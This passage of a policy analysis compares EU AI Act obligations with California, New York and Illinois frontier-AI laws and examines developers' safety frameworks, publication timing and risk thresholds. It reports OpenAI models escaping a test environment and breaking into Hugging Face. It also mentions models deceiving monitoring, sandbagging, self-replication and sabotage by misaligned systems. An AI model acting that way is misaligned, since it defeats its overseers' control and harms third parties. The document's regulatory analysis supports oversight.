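A company must send the AI Office a safety and security model report before placing a model on the EU market. The report describes the model's architecture, its capabilities and how the company intends it to work. It also documents how the company identified, analysed and mitigated risks, the role of independent evaluators, and the safeguards in place. The AI Office can use the report to check whether the company met the Code's standards for evaluations, security and risk acceptance.

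The model report overlaps with the system cards that developers already publish. But because it is written for a regulator rather than the public, it can include details that would help an attacker if published, and the regulator can ask follow-up questions.

#### What the public sees

A signatory only has to publish a summary of its framework and of each model report, and only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. It can also redact the summary of a report. A company that concludes that publication would not reduce any risk can share both documents only with the AI Office.

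This makes it harder to tell from outside which companies have a framework. The Future of Life Institute found none from Mistral, a French company that has signed the Code. If Mistral has a model in the systemic-risk class, it may have given the AI Office a framework that nobody else has seen. Counts of published frameworks, including METR's, can miss such frameworks.

The argument for confidentiality is that a company can be franker with a regulator than with the public, especially about weaknesses in its safeguards. But confidentiality also prevents researchers, journalists and rival companies from checking whether the company keeps its promises, so the AI Office's skill and staffing matter much more.

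### Who signed, and what Meta must do instead

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories in September 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and, TechInformed reported, criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach". Meta did not sign, having complained that the Code was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path". The list included no Chinese developers.

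The Code is voluntary and has no signing deadline, although the European Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, according to its *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline, but companies had incentives to sign. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

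A company that signs the Code can still be found in breach of the Act. The Omnibus states in its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. A signatory can point to the Code as evidence that it complies, and the Commission has confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Following a European harmonised standard would put a company in a stronger position, because Article 55 creates a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers.

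Under Article 55, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a company that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Meta therefore has the same four duties as its competitors. It can choose its own methods of meeting them, but it must show the Commission that those methods are adequate.

The article does not define "adequate". Meta could presumably submit its own Frontier AI Framework with its test results, security measures and incident-reporting procedure. It would also have to explain how it deals with any systemic risk that the framework leaves out. Because Meta has not signed the Code, it does not have to submit a model report in the form the Code prescribes. But officials who have spent a year reading its competitors' reports will probably compare Meta's submission with them. Meta has more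 freedom than the signatories to choose its methods, but it is less certain that the Commission will accept them.

### Fines and other powers

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a website for compliance staff. The percentage is the higher limit for providers with turnover above €500 million.

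For Alder, the invented company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. For Birch, it would be €15 million, more than a tenth of its yearly revenue.

The European Commission can do more than fine providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it lists powers to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require measures that reduce its risks. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company that sells one leading model across Europe, losing that market could cost much more than a fine.

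According to the same page, the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical dialogue with developers, and it uses its formal powers only when dialogue isn't enough. The office had held such dialogues since 2025 and planned to continue them after August 2026. Developers therefore have a chance to correct problems before they face a penalty, but outsiders may never learn what the problems were.

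The office can also learn about problems through a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Signatories commit not to retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. Staff whose contracts fall under EU law have separate legal protection.

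### The EU and the states compared

| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models on the EU market trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions in both directions; no revenue threshold | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP; the fullest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| Which risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; loss of control. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
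| What goes to the regulator | Notice of each covered model, the framework, a report before each model's release, incident reports | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use; disclosure statements in New York and Illinois; redacted audit reports in Illinois |
| What goes to the public | Summaries of the framework and model reports, only where necessary for systemic risk | The framework and a transparency report for each new model, with redactions; audit summaries and redacted audit reports in Illinois |
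| Safety or disclosure | Safety: the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks | Mainly disclosure: the developer must describe its approach and then follow it |

The last row shows the most important difference. If a company published an undemanding framework and followed it to the letter, California's Attorney General would have little to object to. Even the Illinois auditor has to check only whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The European Commission could tell the same company that its safeguards are inadequate and require better ones.

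The EU's advantage is smaller in practice than this suggests, because under the Code each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office then has to judge whether they are good enough. How much safety the Act requires will depend on how often the office is willing to reject a company's criteria.

The state laws have an advantage, because a developer violates them by breaking its own published framework. In the EU, a signatory that ignored the framework it gave the AI Office would be breaking a voluntary code, and the Commission would presumably still have to show that the company had failed in one of its duties under the Act before fining it.

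A developer can use one document to meet both the EU's and California's requirements, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework. It then has to publish for California what the EU would usually let it keep private, so Europeans may learn more about a company's framework through California's law than through the EU's.

### A stolen model

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents, and the Code sets the deadlines. As METR lists them, a signatory has:

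- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Suppose Alder has signed the Code and sells its new model in Europe. In May 2027, thieves copy the model's weights and then use the model to attack a European power grid. Suppose also that Alder learns of each event, and of its model's part in it, on the day shown in the table, and that the deadlines run from that day.

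| What Alder learns | Report due in the EU | Report due in the states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May: thieves have copied the weights | 8 May | None |
| 10 May: they have used the model to black out a region | 12 May | None, if nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion |
| 12 May: a hospital patient has died because of the blackout | 22 May | 15 May in New York and Illinois, 27 May in California |
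| 14 May: the blackout has also caused serious property damage | 29 May | No new deadline, if the damage stays below $1 billion |

In the EU, Alder must report the theft even if nobody is hurt. In California, New York and Illinois, the theft does not become a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt, so Alder could lawfully report nothing there for the first nine days. The patient's death makes the theft reportable in those states too, if the authorities accept that the death resulted from it. If the blackout still threatens other patients on 12 May, Alder must also alert a suitable authority by 13 May under the 24-hour rule.

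After its first reports, Alder must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. If Alder resolves it on 30 June, the final report is due by 29 August. The reports must explain the root cause and the chain of events, and describe what Alder has done or recommends to correct the problem. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, in the Commission's view, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice.

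New York and Illinois have stricter reporting rules than the EU in some cases. After a death, they require a report within three days, while the EU allows ten. They also require a report when a model deceives its developer's monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows. The Code's four categories do not obviously include such deception. Latham & Watkins criticise the Code for leaving the criteria for serious incidents unclear, so a European signatory might have to decide for itself whether to report a model that had deceived its monitoring.

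## When the developers published, and how far the deadlines explain it

One framework published since 2025 clearly owes its date to a legal deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests a much broader pattern. One of its key findings is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "published and updated fuller frameworks" as the American and European deadlines approached. It does not state that the deadlines caused the updates, but many readers will take it that way.

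### The timeline

The table lists the framework versions alongside the legal dates. The signing date of SB 53 comes from Goodwin (2025), a law firm, and the dates for Meta and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute (2025).

| Date | Legal event | Framework published or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 |
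| 14 May 2025 | | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 |
| 10 July 2025 | Commission releases the EU Code of Practice | |
| 14 July 2025 | | Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin | |
| 20 August 2025 | | xAI, Risk Management Framework |
| 22 September 2025 | | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | |
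| 19 December 2025 | New York's governor signs the original RAISE Act | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| 24 February 2026 | | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 |
| 27 March 2026 | New York's governor signs the amended RAISE Act | |
| 2 April 2026 | | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 |
| 17 April 2026 | | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
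| 29 April 2026 | | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 |
| 26 May 2026 | | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 |
| 28 May 2026 | Illinois's legislature passes SB 315, on this day or the day before | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | |
| 8 July 2026 | | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
| 27 July 2026 | The EU's Digital Omnibus enters into force | |
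| 2 August 2026 | Commission can fine model providers | |
| 18 August 2026 | | OpenAI announces a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act and first Illinois duties take effect | |

Between the release of the Code in July 2025 and the start of EU fines in August 2026, the developers published eleven of these documents. Seven came out within two weeks of a legal event, only slightly more than the five or six expected by chance. There were ten legal events in those thirteen months, so about half of all days fell within two weeks of one.

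If deadlines drove publication, developers would probably publish shortly before a duty or power began. Duties or powers began on only three dates in that period: 2 August 2025, 1 January 2026 and 2 August 2026. Three documents came out in the month before one of these dates.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the clearest case of a deadline explaining when a developer published. Anthropic released it 13 days before SB 53 took effect and opened the announcement with the law's effective date. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), no other major AI company had yet detailed how it would comply.

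Meta published version 1.1 of its framework 19 days before the EU duties began. The timing is consistent with the deadline having prompted the release, but Meta refused to sign the Code, and the Act didn't require it to publish a framework.

Anthropic published version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy 25 days before the Commission could impose fines. The timing was probably a coincidence. Anthropic mentions no legal requirement in the changelog. It explains that it was settling a dispute over the meaning of one threshold, limiting who sees the most sensitive passages of its risk reports as the company grew, and giving itself up to 30 days between a report's cut-off date and its publication.

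These dates are an incomplete record. Signatories of the Code can keep their frameworks confidential, so the table may leave out some that were written because of the August 2025 deadline. The Future of Life Institute also credits Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks in 2026, but its key findings give no dates to compare with the deadlines.

### The two-document arrangement

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the safety and security framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. OpenAI therefore appears to have three documents: the Preparedness Framework, which is its own policy; the Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce; and a fuller text for the AI Office.

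The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal document, covers only models that meet the legal definitions. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and "in some cases" to internal use, where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. The voluntary Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, can use its own definition of catastrophic risk, and also has rules for models still in development. OpenAI acted on a threshold in the Preparedness Framework when it paused work on Astra in August 2026, months after publishing the Frontier Governance Framework.

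OpenAI's documents are not completely separate, because the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs releases. California's Attorney General could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the enforceable text, though a court might disagree.

Anthropic's compliance framework is meant to satisfy SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The company's Responsible Scaling Policy still describes what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

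Anthropic says that its compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, none of which has its own threshold in version 3.4 of the policy, so the framework is not just a weaker copy of the policy. But Anthropic promises in the policy to publish any change by the day it takes effect, while SB 53 allows a company 30 days after a material change.

There is a good case for keeping the documents separate. If everything a company published about safety became a legal duty, its lawyers would have reason to remove anything ambitious or experimental. A separate policy lets the company set goals it might miss. But the company also decides which of its promises the state can enforce, and it has an obvious interest in excluding the burdensome ones.

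Google DeepMind appears to use a similar arrangement, since its April 2026 framework links to a compliance framework for SB 53. Meta's and xAI's arrangements are less clear. Both companies published their 2025 texts before SB 53 became law, so they can't have written them to satisfy the final act. But SB 53 does not require a new document, so either company could have used an existing framework that covered the ten matters.

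### What OpenAI relied on from January to May 2026

California required OpenAI to have a published framework from 1 January 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have named a document as its California framework until 28 May. Until then, its Preparedness Framework seems to have served as one.

The best evidence comes from a February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first released model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that it reached that threshold. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. According to the group, the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against a High model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI had released the model without them.

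OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In Nolan's account, OpenAI never replied that the Preparedness Framework was a voluntary policy and not its California framework, which would have been an obvious defence if it had published another framework for California.

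If this reading is right, OpenAI met California's deadline with a document it had last updated in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, and the deadline did not cause it to publish anything new. The February dispute may have had more effect, because it showed OpenAI the trouble that could follow when outsiders read its policy as a legal text. In the document that followed in May, OpenAI put its legal department in charge of updates.

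Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Published Its AI Governance Framework Before the Laws Required It* is wrong about California, where the duty to publish one had applied for almost five months. The article dates the Illinois vote on SB 315 to the day before OpenAI published. That vote is unlikely to have prompted the document, because OpenAI does not mention Illinois in it and could hardly have written and approved 20 pages overnight.

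Politics in Washington is a more plausible explanation for the timing. On 2 June, five days after publishing the framework, OpenAI released a blueprint for a federal law based on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders the same week. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described California, New York and Illinois as moving the country towards a common baseline. OpenAI could defend that position more easily once it had a public document written to meet California's law. This explanation is still inferred from timing, so it deserves some of the same suspicion as the deadline theory.

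The start of EU fines in August 2026 may also have influenced the timing. Two days before they began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) presented the two frameworks together as part of the company's work under the Code. But the Frontier Governance Framework had already been public for two months.

### Where the law changed the text

Legal requirements explain the content of the compliance documents better than deadlines explain when the documents were published. But a framework that covers the same risks as a law wasn't necessarily shaped by it, because legislators borrowed from the frameworks first.

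The first frameworks were about two years old when California's legislature passed SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the bill carries out the recommendations of a June 2025 report. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy helped inform early AI rules, and gives the California and New York laws and the EU Code as examples. If a company's compliance framework and a statute both mention biological weapons, the statute may have drawn on that company's earlier policy.

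OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is better evidence, because manipulation is something the law requires developers to cover and the company's own policy had left out. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (April 2025) that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, manipulation returned as one of four risk categories in the Frontier Governance Framework, the same four that the Code requires.

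OpenAI does not seem to have changed its mind about manipulation. Its document covers the subject because of the Code, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", has not yet set risk tiers or a threshold, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Smaller details also suggest that lawyers shaped OpenAI's framework. Its definition of loss of control includes conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, the same crimes that SB 53 lists. OpenAI also promises to publish the reasons for a material change within 30 days and to review the framework at least every 12 months, the same time limits that SB 53 sets.

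The evidence for Google DeepMind is weaker. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its framework. Google has signed the Code, which covers manipulation, and SB 53 requires large developers to address internal use. But Google DeepMind does not attribute the framework to any law in its overview, and it could have added all three subjects for its own reasons.

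The laws have also influenced the advice that companies receive. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework in November that draws mainly on the EU Code, with existing company policies and SB 53 as secondary sources. METR warns that the template is not what it would recommend if there were no legal requirements. A company that starts from it will produce a document with the Code's structure, and METR doubts that this is enough to keep risks acceptable.

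### Revisions with other causes

Several important revisions had little to do with any deadline. OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the EU released the Code. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the update's aims as a sharper focus on the most important risks, stronger requirements for reducing them, and clearer guidance on how the company tests, governs and discloses.

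Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Capability tests had produced ambiguous results, so Anthropic struggled to persuade others that a model had become dangerous.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company might find the protections for more capable models impossible to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

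Anthropic hoped in 2023 that governments would be acting by the time models reached the higher levels, but it now says they have moved slowly. By this account, Anthropic gave up some unilateral commitments partly because governments had done too little. That is nearly the opposite of the claim that approaching deadlines produced fuller frameworks.

This explanation deserves some caution, because a company that wanted to keep up with its competitors would have good reason to describe the change as realism. But the legal explanation also has a problem, because SB 53 did not require Anthropic to change its voluntary policy. The law applies to the compliance framework, which Anthropic had published two months earlier.

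Anthropic had written in December that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. It explained its February rewrite publicly and at length, but SB 53 did not prevent a company from withdrawing a substantive commitment that existed only in its voluntary policy.

#### OpenAI's planned rewrite

OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after its models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that critics thought OpenAI had passed its highest threshold without acknowledging it. Nathan Calvin asked whether the company disputed that the model was Critical for cybersecurity, and whether it planned to have matching safeguards in place before going further. The founder of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework put the model at the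 Critical level.

On 18 August OpenAI announced the rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* says the reason was that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI stressed that it wasn't simply reacting to the breach. Constantin attributes the rewrite to both the breach and the finding that Astra might be Critical, and notes that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. Outside organisations were to help with the rewrite.

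OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. When it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 update. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new practices, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also said it now thought frontier models should be trained without live internet access, and that it monitored every internal deployment where a model can use tools.

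OpenAI has therefore changed its practices but not yet its main policy. California can't enforce the new practices as part of a framework while they appear only in a blog post.

The July incident also led OpenAI to ask for a stricter rule than the one it had to follow, a reversal of its usual relationship with regulators. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, because the escape had not triggered any disclosure rule.

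### Whether enforceable promises become vaguer

SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. The evidence that they have done so is suggestive but thin.

The best comparison is between OpenAI's two documents, since the same company wrote both. The Preparedness Framework attaches safeguards to its High and Critical levels. The Frontier Governance Framework also divides risks into tiers, but does not say which safeguards a model needs at each tier. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says that it "may" seek outside experts' views. Nobody could repeat the Midas Project's accusation under this newer framework, because it does not require particular safeguards against deception at any particular cybersecurity level.

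The enforceable document still contains some firm commitments. OpenAI states that it will not deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that it will decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The first commitment is hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

The February dispute shows why a company might prefer loose wording. OpenAI defended itself partly by calling its own text ambiguous. Calvin replied that it did not look ambiguous to him, but OpenAI could not have made that argument if the wording had been clearer.

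However, frameworks were becoming less specific before any state could enforce them. Months before SB 53 became law, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified". The review argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

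Anthropic had started even earlier. The first version of its policy called for evaluations every three months, specified how much computing power to use for elicitation, and required a safety margin between tests and thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the required margin. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months and replaced some of the exact figures with general requirements. Anthropic argued that the short interval had led to rushed testing and that specific methods soon became outdated.

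Anthropic faced no legal penalty for being three days late, but it still responded by loosening the rule. Embarrassment and inconvenience can be enough to make a company avoid precise promises, so SB 53 should not be blamed for all the vagueness after January 2026. The law probably strengthens a tendency that already existed.

The strength of that effect depends on how likely a company is to get caught. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project built its case by comparing OpenAI's public framework with what the company published about the model. Outsiders can do this only when a promise is specific and they can see whether the company kept it. Companies therefore have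 the most reason to be vague about promises that the public could otherwise check.

New York's law may lead developers to write more detailed frameworks from 1 January 2027, because it requires more detail than California's. OpenAI's current framework mentions California and the EU but not New York. If the next version specifies which safeguards each tier requires, that would be better evidence that a deadline changed a framework than most of the dates in the timeline.

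## The risks the frameworks cover and the thresholds they set

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's voluntary policy does not. Only Google DeepMind sets one for manipulation. Nearly all the thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers, so it is often unclear how anyone outside a company could tell that a model had crossed one.

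### How the companies choose what to cover

OpenAI has the most explicit rule. Under its Preparedness Framework, it tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can trace a path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the danger.
- Severe: the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
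- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework with partly informing this list.

Under the second criterion, OpenAI leaves even a grave risk off the tracked list if nobody can build a good test for it. It puts such risks into "research categories", which it studies without setting a High or Critical level. The five categories are acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

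OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, defines a risk as severe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to the figures in the state laws. These figures are dozens of times lower than the Preparedness Framework's for deaths and hundreds of times lower for damage. Yet OpenAI has not lowered its capability thresholds to match, and both documents describe the dangerous levels of biological and cyber capability in almost the same words.

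Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets a "critical capability level" at the minimum capability a model would need to follow one. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. So far it has set these only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for the combined area of AI research and misalignment.

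Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary policy has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- holding enough trust and access inside an important organisation that a misaligned model could commit disastrous sabotage;
- automating or dramatically accelerating research in fields such as AI, energy, robotics and weapons.

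Fixed lists like these can miss dangers nobody has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether other areas could produce severe risks, but gives no procedure or timetable for adding one.

### Chemical and biological weapons

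The companies agree most closely on weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI each set a lower threshold for helping novices with known weapons and a higher one for helping to create new weapons.

OpenAI sets its High level at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables people with a basic relevant technical background to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance means help beyond what they would have with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any single model crossing the threshold.

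Anthropic's lower threshold is a little narrower, because the model must help people deploy a weapon as well as make or obtain it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that could guide a novice through making a toxin but not spreading it might therefore reach OpenAI's High level but stay below Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic's higher threshold concerns weapons that could cause events as bad as COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic defines it using a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI, or with only the best models of 2023, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of the specialist and complete the whole project, from designing the agent to releasing it. Anthropic revised this threshold in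 May 2026 to more closely match the danger it had in mind.

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical level in either of two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the deadly and easily transmitted agents in the US Centers for Disease Control's top class. Or it could complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

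These definitions could classify the same model differently. A fully automated laboratory that produced a known, regulated pathogen would be Critical under OpenAI's framework but would not meet Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. A model that helped a world-leading specialist invent something more dangerous would fit OpenAI's wording better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's threshold depends on whether the model can replace that specialist.

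Neither company has a specific threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons in its voluntary policy. OpenAI argues that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Its legal document nominally covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the two upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. Google DeepMind treats all four as a single area and sets both tracked and critical levels for it.

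### Cyberattack

OpenAI places a model at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

The Critical level, which OpenAI applied to Astra in September 2026, is much more demanding. A model reaches it if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches the level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems, given only a general goal.

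In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI divides the same abilities into three tiers. The third has nearly the same wording as Critical. The second resembles High but specifies that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The first covers models that add little to public resources or help with known methods of attack. It brings back something like the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions.

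Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyberattack threshold. Anthropic's transparency page lists cybersecurity among the other areas the company studies, and the company assesses cyber offence in tiers under its separate compliance framework. If Anthropic built a model with Astra's hacking ability, that ability alone would not cross any of the policy's four thresholds. It could still help the model cross the threshold for misaligned systems, since a model that is skilled at hacking has more ways to commit sabotage.

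This omission is odd because the federal legislation that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would require developers to test their models for four categories of risk, including offensive cyber operations, and show how they had reduced the danger. Anthropic could reply that its voluntary policy is only for the most extreme risks and that the compliance framework deals with the rest. It also prohibits ransomware development and asks security professionals to apply for access to some riskier uses. But the voluntary policy doesn't tie those restrictions to a public threshold, so readers can't tell what level of hacking ability would make Anthropic strengthen them.

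Google DeepMind includes cyberattack among the areas with critical levels. It has not added a lower, tracked level for it.

### Automated AI research

The companies worry about models that do AI research because they could make every other danger arrive sooner, even though they harm nobody directly. Anthropic warns that such research alone could accelerate progress until all the other threats develop very quickly. OpenAI fears that its oversight methods would no longer keep up.

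#### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic considers its threshold met if either of two things happens.

One threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5". If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models costing up to $5 billion a year would qualify. Models that could do nearly all of the work but still needed a few human researchers would not qualify, even if they had greatly changed the company.

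The other is a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations, in each case without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

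Doubling the rate of progress means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, developers use 3 times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which has the same effect as using 9 times as much computing power with the old algorithms. Two ordinary years would bring 9 × 9, or 81 times as much, so doubled progress would mean an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

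Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because researchers are only one input. Suppose AI tools let every researcher do twice as much, and this doubles the pace at which algorithms improve, so that they become 9 times as efficient in a year instead of 3. If the company can still only triple its computing power, the total increase is 27-fold (3 × 9), or a year and a half of ordinary progress. To reach 81-fold with the same supply of chips, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three times their usual pace. Even 27-fold may be optimistic, because researchers who are twice as productive may have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

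#### How the test has changed

Anthropic has had trouble writing this definition. Version 3.0 described the test as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, and version 3.1 specified faster progress.

Under Version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic would also not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a 3-fold increase a year without the tools, and that they keep it at 9-fold. The tools have doubled the rate, since a 9-fold increase equals two successive 3-fold increases, but an outside observer would see no acceleration. Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep slowing progress, the overall trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic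 self-improvement. AI could therefore be responsible for half of all progress at the company without triggering this test.

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had a separate threshold, which served as an earlier warning point, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, and the current version no longer has that threshold.

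Given the timing, readers may suspect that Anthropic removed a threshold it was about to cross. In its defence, crossing the old threshold mainly meant that Anthropic had to explain how it was dealing with the risk of misaligned models, and the current policy calls for a similar argument under another threshold. Anthropic concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research might be sensible.

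#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

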